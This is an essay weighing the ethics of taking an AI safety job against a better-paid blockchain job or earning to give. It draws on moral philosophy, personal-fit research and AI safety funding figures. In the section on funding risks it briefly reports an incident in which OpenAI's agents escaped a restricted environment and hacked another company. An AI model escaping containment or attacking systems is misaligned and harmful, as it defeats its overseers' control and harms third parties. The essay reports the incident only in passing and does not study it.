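Singer also offers a weaker principle, which requires us to prevent *very* bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Under this principle, an engineer could decline an office job to stay at home with a sick parent, since such care is surely morally significant, but not to earn a higher salary for luxuries such as fashionable clothes, which are not. Both principles concern what is in our power to prevent, and no single safety researcher can count on preventing anything. Applying them to AI therefore requires treating a small chance of averting a vast harm like the certainty of averting a smaller one.

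Peter Unger defended a similar view in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In one of his cases, Bob has put most of his savings into a rare Bugatti. A runaway trolley is about to kill a child, and Bob can save the child only by diverting the trolley into his car. Most people think he must do so, even if he loses his comfortable retirement. Unger argues that we owe similar sacrifices to distant strangers, which would make a lower salary a poor reason to turn down work on AI risk.

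Most people think morality is less demanding than this. Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, tries to say how much less. He would let each person count their own interests a certain number of times more heavily than other people's. You may then choose a job that does less good than another if

good lost by your choice ≤ M × what the better job would cost you

where M is the extra weight. Scheffler does not give M a value. He also leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that nobody ever has to make them, however high the stakes.

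To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that taking an office-based safety job would be as bad for the engineer as losing five years of life, and that each person saved gains 40 years. On the lowest published estimate, a safety career saves 80 lives in expectation, or 3,200 years, so the engineer may decline the job if M is at least about 640. On the logarithmic model, the career saves about 56,000 lives after allowing for a replacement, so M would have to be at least about 450,000.

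Many people do something like counting themselves 640 times as heavily as a stranger, monstrous as that sounds. Someone who spends $4,000 on a holiday could have given it to a charity that saves a life for about that much. If the holiday is worth as much to them as ten extra days of life, they are counting themselves nearly 1,500 times as heavily as the person they could have saved. Singer would say that the holiday is wrong too. Someone who thinks it is permissible can also excuse the engineer on the lowest estimate, but would need a far larger M to do so on the logarithmic model. So on Scheffler's view, a smaller effect makes the preferred job easier to justify, though there is always some reason to take the other one.

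The rule is also stricter than it first looks, because the preferred job has to pass the test against *every* better option. Even if the engineer shows that an office job would make them too miserable, they must still compare blockchain with a remote safety job, which might do almost as much good at a much smaller personal cost. If the remote job does the same good at half the personal cost, M has to be twice as large to justify choosing blockchain.

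Scheffler's rule gives less protection to someone whose preferred job adds to the risk. He observes that people can usually avoid doing harm and still be free to do many other things, while a duty to help can take up most of their time. An engineer who must not build more dangerous AI systems can still take almost any other job, whereas one who must do safety work has very few to choose from. With the same value of M, someone could therefore be free to turn down a safety job but not to take a harmful one, even if both choices would raise the risk by the same amount.

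However large M is, high enough stakes will outweigh it. Tim Mulgan's *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) proposes a permission in which the required sacrifice does not rise in proportion to the good at stake. A fixed limit on sacrifice would have a similar advantage, since it would protect people however high the estimated stakes were. But the limit would have to be very low to excuse someone from taking a lower salary that was still comfortable.

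Kagan (1982), in *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, complains that nearly everyone accepts without examination the objection that morality can't be so demanding. He considers three attempts to justify a permission to favour oneself, including Scheffler's, and finds them all inadequate. The permission may still exist, but its defenders rely largely on the intuition that there must be one. That intuition is strongest when the sacrifice is severe, and an engineer choosing between two good jobs would sacrifice much less.

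### Commitments and other good things

Bernard Williams, who invented George the chemist, gives a different reason for letting people keep their own aims. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, he distinguishes ordinary wants from *commitments*, the things a person builds a life around, such as another person, a cause or a career. Utilitarians hold that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, which means people must be ready to drop any commitment when that would produce more well-being. Williams thinks this demand is absurd and calls it an attack on the person's integrity, because they would no longer be acting on their own convictions.

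A cellist could use this defence more easily than the engineer. Williams accepts that, for many ordinary projects, it is reasonable to reply that the calculation already includes them, and a taste for working at home looks like one of those. The only thing resembling a commitment in the engineer's posts is the fear for humanity that led them into machine learning. If that is still what their working life is about, integrity is a reason to take the safety job.

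Williams's argument may not give anyone permission to keep a job. Venkatesh (2022), in *Against commitment*, explains that the argument is about how people regard their projects, not what they ought to do. In another of Williams's cases, a captain will execute 20 prisoners unless a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. Williams thinks that Jim probably ought to shoot, even though killing goes against everything Jim stands for. A person could likewise be deeply committed to a career and still be obliged to leave it.

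Venkatesh adds that people ought to regard their projects as dispensable, because every project depends on other people. A birdwatcher needs binoculars that somebody else made, and a doctor needs patients. In his view, someone who won't consider giving up a project risks becoming alienated from the people who make it possible.

In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) questions whether people should want to be as morally good as possible. Someone whose every action met that standard would spend so much time healing the sick or raising money for Oxfam that they would never read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. Wolf thinks this life would be strangely barren and is glad that neither she nor her closest friends live it. She even dislikes saying that morality *permits* us to have other interests, because that makes them sound like excuses. She thinks they can be good reasons in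 themselves, and that a person can be "perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral". In *Saints*, Adams (1984) replies that real saints, such as Francis of Assisi, have tended to be eccentric and unusually joyful.

Whoever is right about saints, taking a safety job doesn't make someone a saint. Someone who tests AI models for $160,000 a year still has evenings and weekends to play the oboe. Wolf's argument would give a gifted musician a reason to turn down safety work that required giving up music. It gives much less reason to someone choosing between two software jobs, unless one would let them develop a talent or pursue an interest that the other would crowd out. On her view, a bigger salary matters only insofar as it pays for something worth having.

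### Guzey's case against these careers

The blogger Alexey Guzey thinks people have good reason to avoid careers built around existential risk, even if they would enjoy them. *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk* starts from a belief Guzey describes as almost metaphysical, that paying attention to something brings more of it into the world. The essay also makes three arguments that don't depend on metaphysics.

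One worry is that someone whose career depends on a danger has an incentive to believe it is real and unsolved, because they would lose that career otherwise. Guzey compares this to a government department that reports progress on its problem every year and always needs more staff. This is a good reason to discount what safety researchers say about the size of the risk. But an engineer whose salary comes from an AI company has an incentive to believe that the risk is small, so anyone who discounts the researchers' opinions should discount the engineer's as well.

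Guzey also regrets that brilliant people worry about extinction when they could have been curing diseases or making great art. This is an argument for medicine and art, but it doesn't support someone who would otherwise choose the best-paid remote job.

The remaining argument is that warnings can backfire. Guzey cites Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky probably did more than anyone else to speed up AGI, because his warnings drew people into AI and inspired Altman to start OpenAI. This, like the early grant to OpenAI, is evidence that safety work can do net harm. It counts most against publicity and much less against, say, testing a model for deception.

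Guzey makes an exception for work on a giant asteroid due to hit Earth in ten years, which would be admirable because the problem is concrete and people would deal with it and move on. Many people who work on AI safety see their own problem similarly, with a deadline some time in the 2030s. They disagree with Guzey mainly about whether the danger is concrete enough. Someone who is unsure could partly follow Guzey's advice by working on AI safety for a few years while keeping up skills useful elsewhere.

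### When a preference predicts usefulness

A preference is something a person might have to give up, but it can also be evidence of their personal fit for a job, and so of how much good they would do in it. The EA Forum's *Personal fit* page defines fit as a person's productivity in the job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. Someone with a fit of 2 would be twice as productive as the average alternative candidate.

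Poor fit matters even more when someone else wants the job. In the earlier example of a safety post, your effect was 44% of your output, because a possible replacement would have supplied the other 56% in expectation. If you disliked the work so much that you produced only 60% of what you could, your effect would drop from 44% to 4%. If you produced only half, the organisation would be better off without you, at least if the person you displaced left the field. A strong dislike of safety work can therefore be a good reason to leave it to others, even if you give your own interests no extra weight.

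But dislike has to reduce output a great deal to have this effect, and research suggests that the link between liking a job and doing it well is modest. In 2001, Timothy Judge and colleagues combined 312 samples, with about 54,000 workers, and estimated a correlation of 0.30 between job satisfaction and performance. Satisfaction then accounts for about 9% of the variation in how well people do, and some of that may be because doing well makes people happier. In 2011, Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.14 between measures of vocational interests and job performance. These are averages over ordinary jobs, and interest could matter more in research, where people have to motivate themselves through long periods without results.

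How much someone likes a kind of work is also an imperfect guide to how good they would be at it. A commenter on *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* thought the two were more closely connected, and gave the example of a young person who cares about climate change and then learns about AI risk. The commenter said that even if this person could excel in AI safety, they would have to compete with people who already have expertise and find the subject more exciting. This seems right about a newcomer. An experienced machine learning engineer already has much of the expertise, so a lack of excitement is weaker evidence that they would do badly.

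How much a preference should count also depends on what it is for. An engineer who loves debugging large systems and hates writing papers has learned something about which safety job to look for. *Personal fit*, an older 80,000 Hours article, describes fit as often the most important factor once someone has identified some promising paths. Being twice as good at blockchain as at AI safety doesn't make blockchain the better way to reduce AI risk, because even good blockchain work does almost nothing to reduce it.

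A person can learn very little about where they would be useful from their wish for a high salary, since almost everyone has that wish. The salary an employer offers is more informative, but it measures the employee's value to that employer. A cryptocurrency exchange may offer $400,000 to someone whose work there will have no effect on AI risk. Pay is not a reliable guide to enjoyment either. Judge and colleagues found in 2010 that its correlation with job satisfaction was only 0.15. In the opening chapter of his 2026 book, Todd draws on a review of three decades of research and finds little support for the idea that a dream job is easy and well paid.

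Someone who is unsure about their fit can start with small tests. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* suggests spending a few hours reading about a field, then up to 20 hours talking to people in it, then one to four weeks on a short project, before committing to an internship or a degree. An engineer could do even the short project without leaving their job, and would learn much more from it than from imagining whether they would enjoy the work.

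### Refusing to work in an office

The engineer's wish to work remotely is partly evidence of fit, since some people concentrate better at home. *There is no EA sorting hat*, a post about why nobody can simply assign people to careers, lists constraints such as an unusual time zone that a person should take into account. But a preference about where to work can favour blockchain over AI safety only by affecting which jobs are available.

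Suppose that an office-based safety job would avert 7 microdooms, a remote safety job 3, and a blockchain job none. An engineer who chooses blockchain can truthfully say that their work makes no difference to AI risk, but they forgo the chance to avert 7 microdooms. Their refusal to work in an office accounts for 4 of these. They can't use it to excuse the other 3, which they could have averted in the remote safety job.

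The engineer also cannot use the low impact of remote work to justify insisting on it, because their insistence is why the impact is low. They need to know how much good they would do if they dropped the condition, and whether that is enough to make dropping it worthwhile. Without that comparison, anyone could escape any duty by first deciding not to do what it requires.

A person whose effect would be small whatever they chose is in a different position from one whose effect is small because of what they chose. If humanity's fate is already settled, neither working in an office nor moving to San Francisco will change it. A person who can't leave home because of a disability falls between these two cases. Other people could do more in an office, but this person can't work in one, so the fair measure of what they can do is the best job they could actually hold. Caring for a sick parent is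 similar, although the limit comes from a duty instead of an inability. Disliking a commute is only a reason against taking a job, to be weighed against the good the job would do.

How much someone gives up by insisting on remote work depends on which jobs exist. The jobs at Gray Swan and 10a Labs show that some AI safety work can be done remotely, though such jobs may be rare. Someone who has applied for every suitable remote job and been turned down has real evidence that insisting on remote work keeps them out of the field. The engineer in the original posts had only noticed that the most famous companies wanted staff on site.

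### Helping without a new job

The engineer and the commenter both discussed the choice as though a person could help only by joining a technical team. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), recorded in May, Todd called this a common mistake. Organisations that 80,000 Hours considers impactful often report being short of people for operations, which includes management, accounting and hiring. They also need people who can explain the risks to the public, and people in policy and government. Todd thought someone without a background in AI could get into such a role in a couple of months.

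That is possible, but it may not be typical. The hiring figures from MATS and the Centre for Effective Altruism show how many people apply for each place, and an applicant with no record in the field will often lose to someone who has one. To address this problem, Todd recommends taking a short course, then asking people at a particular organisation what one should do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a role there. He also recommends completing a piece of work to show employers.

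For people who keep their present jobs, Todd had three suggestions:

- **Donate.** He thought that careful donors could make a difference, and mentioned METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. It had about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter.
- **Spread ideas.** Many people talk about AI, he said, but few have absorbed what is happening, so even correcting misconceptions on social media is useful.
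- **Build political will.** Companies are unlikely to pause voluntarily, so a pause would need broad public support.

METR would need roughly four to eight years to get through its list at one or two projects a quarter. It most directly lacks people, and a donation would help only if METR could use it to hire them.

An engineer can do the other two things from home in the evening without losing any salary. Four hours a week is about a tenth of a full-time job, and some of that time will achieve nothing, or do harm if the engineer spreads their own mistakes. But the sacrifice is so small that a permission like Scheffler's gives little excuse for doing nothing. Premise 3 could therefore be true of the choice of job without settling what the engineer may do with the rest of the week.

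### Convenient beliefs

The engineer reached a conclusion that fully satisfied their two highest priorities. This gave them a motive to accept weak arguments for it, though it doesn't make the conclusion false. One of the easiest such arguments to accept is that the effort would be pointless.

Psychologists have found that people can feel ineffective even when they know exactly how much good they can do. In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) give this name to a mistaken sense of being ineffective, which arises when people who could help someone are put off by thinking about others they can't help.

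In their first experiment, 94 Swedish students received 70 kronor and a letter from a charity. Some read about one starving child. Others read about two and learned that their money would go to only one of them. Those who read about a single child gave an average of 26.5 kronor, and those who read about two gave 20.2, or 24% less. (The paper describes students putting coins in an envelope but later calls the donations hypothetical, so it is unclear whether they gave real money.)

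A larger experiment, with 543 Americans, measured "warm glow", the good feeling that people expect to get from helping. Everyone imagined donating to help a child and rated the feeling from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 when they saw only that child, 50.8 when they also saw one child they could not help, and 47.1 when they saw six, although they could do the same amount of good each time. The pattern was less clear when there were two children to help. Among people seeing their first scenario, adding one child they could not help raised the average from 55.8 to 60.4, but that difference could easily be chance.

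Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether the extra pictures were merely distracting by replacing the six unreachable children with plain shapes. The warm glow did not fall significantly with the shapes, but it did fall with unpleasant pictures unrelated to the children, such as a shark. The participants seem to have let a bad feeling from one source reduce a good feeling from another, without judging how useful their help would be.

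Not everyone reacts this way. *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World*, an earlier manuscript by Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2014), includes a study in which 662 students saw one child they could help and six they could not. The researchers used answers to two questions to class 203 students as demotivated by the six, 190 as motivated by them, and the rest as neither. The demotivated students offered an average of $9.45 out of an imaginary $25, and the motivated students offered $14.24. No comparison group saw the one child alone, so the motivated students may have been more generous to begin with.

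Related findings have not always held up. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* repeated a well-known experiment on whether compassion fades as the number of victims grows, and found more compassion for many victims than for one. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Neither tested pseudoinefficacy, but both are reasons not to put much weight on a difference of a few points on a warm-glow scale.

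AI safety also differs from these experiments because nobody can point to a particular child whom the engineer would save. If something like pseudoinefficacy occurs here, it would come from dwelling on the possible futures in which the engineer's work changes nothing. Those futures lower the expected value of the work, but an estimate in microdooms already accounts for them, so a person who lowers the estimate again because the work *feels* futile counts them twice.

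People who urge others to work on AI sometimes say it is fine to decline for personal reasons, and ask only that those who decline don't convince themselves that their other work matters more. An engineer could follow this advice by saying "I would rather not", and can still believe the work is valuable. This is less comfortable than saying the work would make no difference, but easier to say honestly.

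The engineer could also test whether they believe that one person's work makes no difference by imagining a remote safety job at twice the blockchain salary. If they would take it and feel pleased to be doing something about AI risk, they don't really believe it.

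## Whether donating can take the place of working on the problem

Someone who decides against safety work can still pay other people to do it. Under premise 4, donating meets whatever else concern about AI risk requires, so a person can keep the job they like without ignoring the danger. But a donation is also one small contribution to a large effort, and the small-impact argument starts from the premise that such contributions make too little difference to matter.

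Suppose the engineer earns $300,000 a year and gives 10% of it to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their users. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that grantmakers at the foundation (formerly Open Philanthropy) recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. At that rate, the engineer's $30,000 would pay to run Redwood for about seven and a half hours. If Redwood one day prevents a catastrophe, it would almost certainly have done so without the donation. Premise 1 is therefore as true of the donation as of a career. If premise 2 is also right, AI risk gives the engineer no weighty reason to donate.

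An organisation of 50 people may well have a better chance of making a difference than one engineer, but a donor who supplies a thousandth of its budget contributes much less to that chance than a typical member of its staff does. This is easy to miss in the LessWrong commenter's advice to give to whichever organisation had the best chance.

### Paying someone better placed

The best reply is that donations go to people who are better suited to the work than the donor. An engineer with no talent for safety research could pay for somebody who has it, just as someone who can't swim can help pay for a good lifeguard.

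This is a sensible reason to donate, but the researcher whom the engineer pays will almost certainly not change the outcome either. If that work is still worth paying for, then a small chance of averting a catastrophe does give people a reason to act, and premise 2 is false. The engineer can then argue only that their money is worth more to the field than their labour. That may be true of a particular person, but showing it takes evidence about that person's abilities, which "one person can make little difference" does not provide.

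A defender could also argue that giving up $30,000 a year is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a career one enjoys, so a small chance of doing good might justify the first and not the second. This position is consistent, but it weighs a small chance of doing good against a sacrifice, and the same weighing applies to the job. If the job would do ten times as much good as the donation and require only five times the sacrifice from the engineer, this reasoning favours the job.

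### Earning to give

The idea of doing good through one's income dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his followers to gain all they could without harming their neighbours, save all they could and give all they could. Unger argued in *Living High and Letting Die* that academics who could earn much more in business would deserve praise for moving there and giving away most of the extra money, and that morality might even require it. 80,000 Hours recommended earning to give in its early years, but by 2015 it thought that only a small proportion of people should do it for long. The best-known person to try it was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of giving away most of the profits and was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

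The main argument for earning to give, which MacAskill illustrated with Sophie, is that anyone else who took the well-paid job would probably not donate. The EA Forum post *Comparing the Impact of Donating a Portion of Income* applies this argument to someone who donates 10% of their salary. Donors can also give to a different organisation when one stops being useful, whereas an employee would have to find a new job.

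One person replying to the post denied that anyone has a duty to maximise their income. They added that the results would be bad overall if everyone assumed good candidates would fill the best roles anyway, and that people often learn whether they are good candidates only by applying. The columnist David Brooks raised a separate worry, that people who take lucrative jobs for altruistic reasons may gradually become less altruistic. Singer answered with examples of people who had kept giving for years.

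None of this applies well to the engineer, who wanted the salary for its own sake. Someone earning to give would move to an office if it paid another $100,000, but the commenter's "some amount" could be $500.

People in safety jobs can donate too, so the engineer's donation should be compared with what the same person would give from a safety salary. Someone who earns $160,000 in a safety job and gives 10% donates $16,000 a year. The engineer's 10% is $30,000, so choosing the better-paid job gives the field only $14,000 more a year, and the field loses a worker.

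### How much of a researcher a donation buys

Safety researchers have no standard price, but job advertisements give some idea. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to who pays for this work, mentions fellowships at Schmidt Sciences for $160,000, with AI alignment among the priority subjects. It also lists two engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 with Survival and Flourishing Corp, whose grant rounds go mostly to reducing existential risk from AI. (Both jobs are remote except for two to four weeks a year in the San Francisco Bay Area. Somebody who took one would be supporting AI safety work at roughly the salary assumed here, with no need to choose between the two.)

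An employer also has to cover taxes, benefits, computing and management. If these add 50% to the salary, which is a guess, a position that pays $160,000 to $300,000 a year costs the employer $240,000 to $450,000. Research that uses a lot of computing can cost far more.

The table compares donating with taking a safety job. It uses the logarithmic model's figure of 16 microdooms for one more career and assumes that the donor gives every year for as long as that career would last. It also favours donating by assuming that every dollar pays for extra work by someone who would otherwise be outside the field.

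| Choice | Share of one post added | Microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety job, if a replacement would supply 56% of your output | 44% | 7 |
| Safety job, if a replacement would supply 90% of it | 10% | 1.6 |
| Donating 10% of $300,000 | 7–13% | 1.1–2 |
| Donating 50% of $300,000 | 33–63% | 5–10 |

For someone who is moderately hard to replace, the safety job does about four to seven times as much good as donating 10% of the salary. For someone who is very easy to replace, the two are about equal. Donating half does roughly as much good as the job in the first case and several times as much in the second.

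A donation can take the place of working on the problem, but usually only if it is large. An engineer who earns $300,000 and gives away half has $150,000 left before tax, $10,000 less than the Schmidt fellow earns. They would still have the work they prefer, and could stay at home to do it, but avoiding a safety job would no longer leave them better off financially.

Hazem estimates that matching a beginner's career in AI safety would take donations of $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities. One reader took this as a reason to do safety research instead of funding it, until another pointed out that the article didn't compare the two. Hazem explained that the article was meant to persuade people who care about global poverty but doubt that AI is dangerous.

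On Hazem's inputs, the student's career adds about half a year of an average researcher's work after the deduction for replacement. A donor to AI safety could match that by paying an average researcher to do half a year of work that would not otherwise happen. At $240,000 to $450,000 a year, this would cost between $120,000 and $230,000 in total, or between $34,000 and $64,000 a year over the student's 3.6 working years, around 1% of the original figure.

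Many engineers could afford to donate that much, so premise 4 looks much stronger for a beginner who would have a short career and whom many others could replace. An experienced engineer would produce more than the student, and so would have to donate more to match that output. Either way, the calculation works only if the money leads to extra research.

### Whether the field is short of money or people

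Money can employ another researcher only if a suitable person is available. If plenty of good candidates are waiting, each of them is easy to replace and a donor can create a new job for one of them. If good candidates are rare, each is hard to replace and extra money may sit unspent. The conditions that make a person's labour less valuable therefore tend to make their money more valuable, and vice versa. (When the shortage is of senior people to supervise beginners, neither a beginner nor a small donation may add much.)

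The amount of money has grown very quickly. The funders in Manifund's list gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
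| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million |

These totals are rough. Some funders give to one another, so the list counts some money twice, and several of the 2026 figures are estimates or targets. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, had not published a list of its safety grants by 1 November.

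Even so, funding has roughly tripled in a year, while the number of technical staff was growing by about 20% a year. If returns to money diminish as returns to people do in the logarithmic model, a dollar given in 2026 achieves about 30% of what it would have in 2025. The engineer's $30,000 was 1/19,000 of total funding in 2025 and is 1/62,000 of the total in 2026.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, thinks people are scarcer than money. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people, followed by $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. In 2026 it also approved $160 million for a single new research organisation, Resolution. The head of its grantmaking in this area wrote that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of staff time is the foundation's main constraint.

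A May 2026 recruitment post from the same foundation, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. If the foundation hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Someone with the right judgement could direct a thousand times as much money in that job as the engineer donates each year, though they would be choosing where the money goes rather than supplying it.

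One commenter, who had sometimes evaluated grants for another funder, found it hard to believe that Coefficient Giving had money it couldn't spend. The commenter could immediately name five organisations, including METR, that could each make good use of another $10 million.

The recruiter gave several possible reasons. An organisation might want to depend less on one funder, and money from other sources is scarcer. It might have good uses for the money that still fall below the foundation's standard. It might have found those uses only recently, or be waiting for a grantmaker with time to look. A small donor can help in the first case by making the organisation less dependent on its main funder, and in the last by giving without waiting for that funder's staff.

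It can be hard to tell whether an organisation is short of money or of people. The summary of Qureshi's interview with Todd cites METR's long list of possible projects and small capacity as an example of why individual donations can matter, but these could equally be reasons to apply for a job there. If METR can find good staff by offering higher salaries, donations help, and Coefficient Giving does encourage the organisations it funds to pay more. At $450,000 a post, though, 15 engineers would each have to give $30,000 to add one person. If METR can't find the right people at any reasonable salary, a capable engineer would help far more by joining than by donating.

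### When a large funder would have paid

Donations can be replaceable too. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a large funder would have paid for a project if you hadn't. If the money you save that funder then sits in an account, your gift adds only 40% of what it appears to. If the funder spends it on something half as good, your gift adds 70%. In general, if *q* is the chance that someone else would have paid and *v* is the value of what they do with the money instead, as a share of the original project's value, the fraction you add is:

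1 − *q* × (1 − *v*)

A donation makes less difference if a foundation would have paid for the same project anyway, just as taking a job makes less difference if the displaced candidate would have done similar work. This possibility limits the main argument for earning to give, which is that your replacement in the well-paid job might never have donated.

A donor can avoid most of this problem by giving where large funders can't or won't. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), the foundation now called Coefficient Giving wrote that Good Ventures, its main source of money, is badly placed to support some organisations and areas. It said it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grants. The foundation had a reason to be optimistic, since it was trying to attract donors. It also now asks the donors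 it works with to give at least $250,000 a year. But by the formula above, even an ordinary gift does more good if no large funder would have made it.

The engineer could also fund small projects. In 2026, a $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but only 33 received money, with an average grant of about $30,300. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from the round, and the engineer's annual donation would have paid for one of average size. Some of those projects may have found money elsewhere, and the reviewers may have endorsed too many projects. Still, these results suggest that some good projects could use more money.

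Small grants can also bring people into the field. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers career transition grants, generally starting at $20,000, to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. With $30,000, the engineer could fund a similar move for someone with better prospects in the field. The engineer could also apply for such a grant.

### The money from Anthropic

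Someone who plans to earn and donate for decades also has to consider how useful later donations will be. Funding could grow much more after Anthropic's IPO than it did in the last year. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the market valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many of the 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

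Employees have already promised a good deal of this. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, estimates staff pledges at $23 billion and the company's matching contributions at $53 billion. It adds that the money will probably go to organisations connected with effective altruism and AI safety. The pledges average more than $4 million per employee, or about 145 years of the engineer's donations. The amounts surely vary widely between employees, and the final sum depends on the share price and on whether people keep their promises.

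Nobody knows how much will reach AI safety. If a tenth of the staff gifts and matching shares did, and donors spent 10% of that each year, it would provide about $760 million a year, two-fifths of all the funding expected in 2026. When asked how large Coefficient Giving might become, its head, Alexander Berger, said he had "basically no idea", because the donors are individuals who will decide for themselves (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

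If the money does arrive, a dollar from the engineer will probably matter less in 2030 than it does now. Coefficient Giving also argues that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Both points favour donating soon over a long career of earning to give. A person with skills the field lacks is in the opposite position, because the new money will create more jobs for them.

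Funding for safety work might also disappear. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. Redwood, one of the groups providing this scrutiny, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted environment and hacked another company. If AI shares fell sharply, groups like Redwood could lose funding even though the systems they examine were no safer. Donors who earn their income elsewhere would then be more valuable, although those working in blockchain might lose their salaries in the same crash.

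### How one donor chose

A person who donates still has to decide where, and this can take a lot of work. Michael Dickens, who commented on Hazem's article, looked for a grantmaker to defer to and found none trustworthy enough (*Where I Am Donating in 2025*, 2025). One reason was Dickens's belief that a large minority of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse. The Survival and Flourishing Fund came closest, but it doesn't make recommendations for individual donors.

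Dickens therefore compared organisations directly, ranking policy and advocacy above technical research because they receive much less money. Among policy and advocacy groups, Dickens preferred those that openly say their priority is the risk of AI escaping human control, and distrusted any that seemed vague about it or eager for power. Some of the money was in an account that can support charities but not political groups, so the two needed separate budgets.

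Dickens chose PauseAI US, which organises peaceful protests and letter-writing campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, and planned to give it $40,000. It was small, no grantmaker supported it, and Dickens thought nobody else was doing its letter-writing work. Such a group is a good target under the formula for replaceable donations, because *q* is close to zero. But a group may also lack funding because grantmakers looked at it and decided that it does harm or achieves nothing. Dickens had studied the research on protests and concluded that peaceful ones probably help, but the best evidence concerned nationwide protests much larger than PauseAI's.

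Dickens accepts something close to premise 1, putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50% and seeing no way to reduce the danger significantly. Dickens considers every available plan bad, including a pause, and thinks most of the expected benefit of protests comes from a small chance that they grow very large. Dickens took the lack of good plans as a reason to look for the least bad one, and was willing to spend $40,000 on it.

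This kind of research is itself work on the problem. One reader reported donating almost $30,000 over the previous year, 70% of it to AI policy organisations, largely because of Dickens's earlier posts. If grantmakers' time is the scarcest resource, an engineer who donates after carefully investigating a few small groups, and publishes the findings, may help more than one who gives the same amount to the best-known organisation. But an engineer who donates so that they can stop thinking about AI risk is unlikely to do this research.

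### Whether a gift must go where it does most good

A defender of premise 4 might answer that giving is optional, so nobody can complain about where a gift goes. The philosophers Joe Horton and Theron Pummer have given reasons to doubt this.

In "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017), Horton imagines that a collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can save one or both of them, but either way the rubble will crush your arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so large. But saving only one child seems wrong, because you could save the other without any further injury. It seems to follow that anyone who isn't going to save both ought to save neither, which is hard to believe because both children would then die instead of one.

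Horton's solution is roughly that a sacrifice excuses only people who are unwilling to make it. If you would give up your arms to save one child, you can't cite the loss of your arms as a reason not to save two, so you ought to save both.

Pummer reached a similar conclusion about charity in "Whether and Where to Give" (2016). Even if you would do nothing wrong by keeping your money, it can be wrong to give it to a charity that does much less good than another you could support without sacrificing more. This duty applies only to people who are going to give. There may be exceptions, such as when a donor has a deep personal attachment to a cause. Comparing organisations also takes time, so a donor need not repeat all of Dickens's research. But Pummer's argument gives us reason to criticise someone who cares about AI risk and gives $30,000 to the first safety group they remember, when an hour's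 reading would have led them to a much better one.

The same reasoning could apply to the choice between donating and working. An engineer who gives away half of a $300,000 salary has shown they are willing to live on $150,000. They therefore can't refuse a $160,000 safety job that would do more good because of the lower salary, although they could still object to the work or the office. For an engineer who gives 10% of the same salary, taking the safety job would be a much larger sacrifice than the one they have agreed to make. Pummer's conditional duty therefore applies to where they donate the $30,000, but not to which job they choose.

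The donor might not give the money to AI safety. At $4,000 a life, donating $30,000 a year to GiveWell's recommended charities would save seven or eight people each year. Someone who believes that a tiny chance of averting an AI catastrophe carries no weight should think this a far better use of the money, and their donation would then have nothing to do with AI risk. If they would still rather support AI safety because so many more lives are at stake, they are acting on the kind of reason they should ignore if premise 2 is true.
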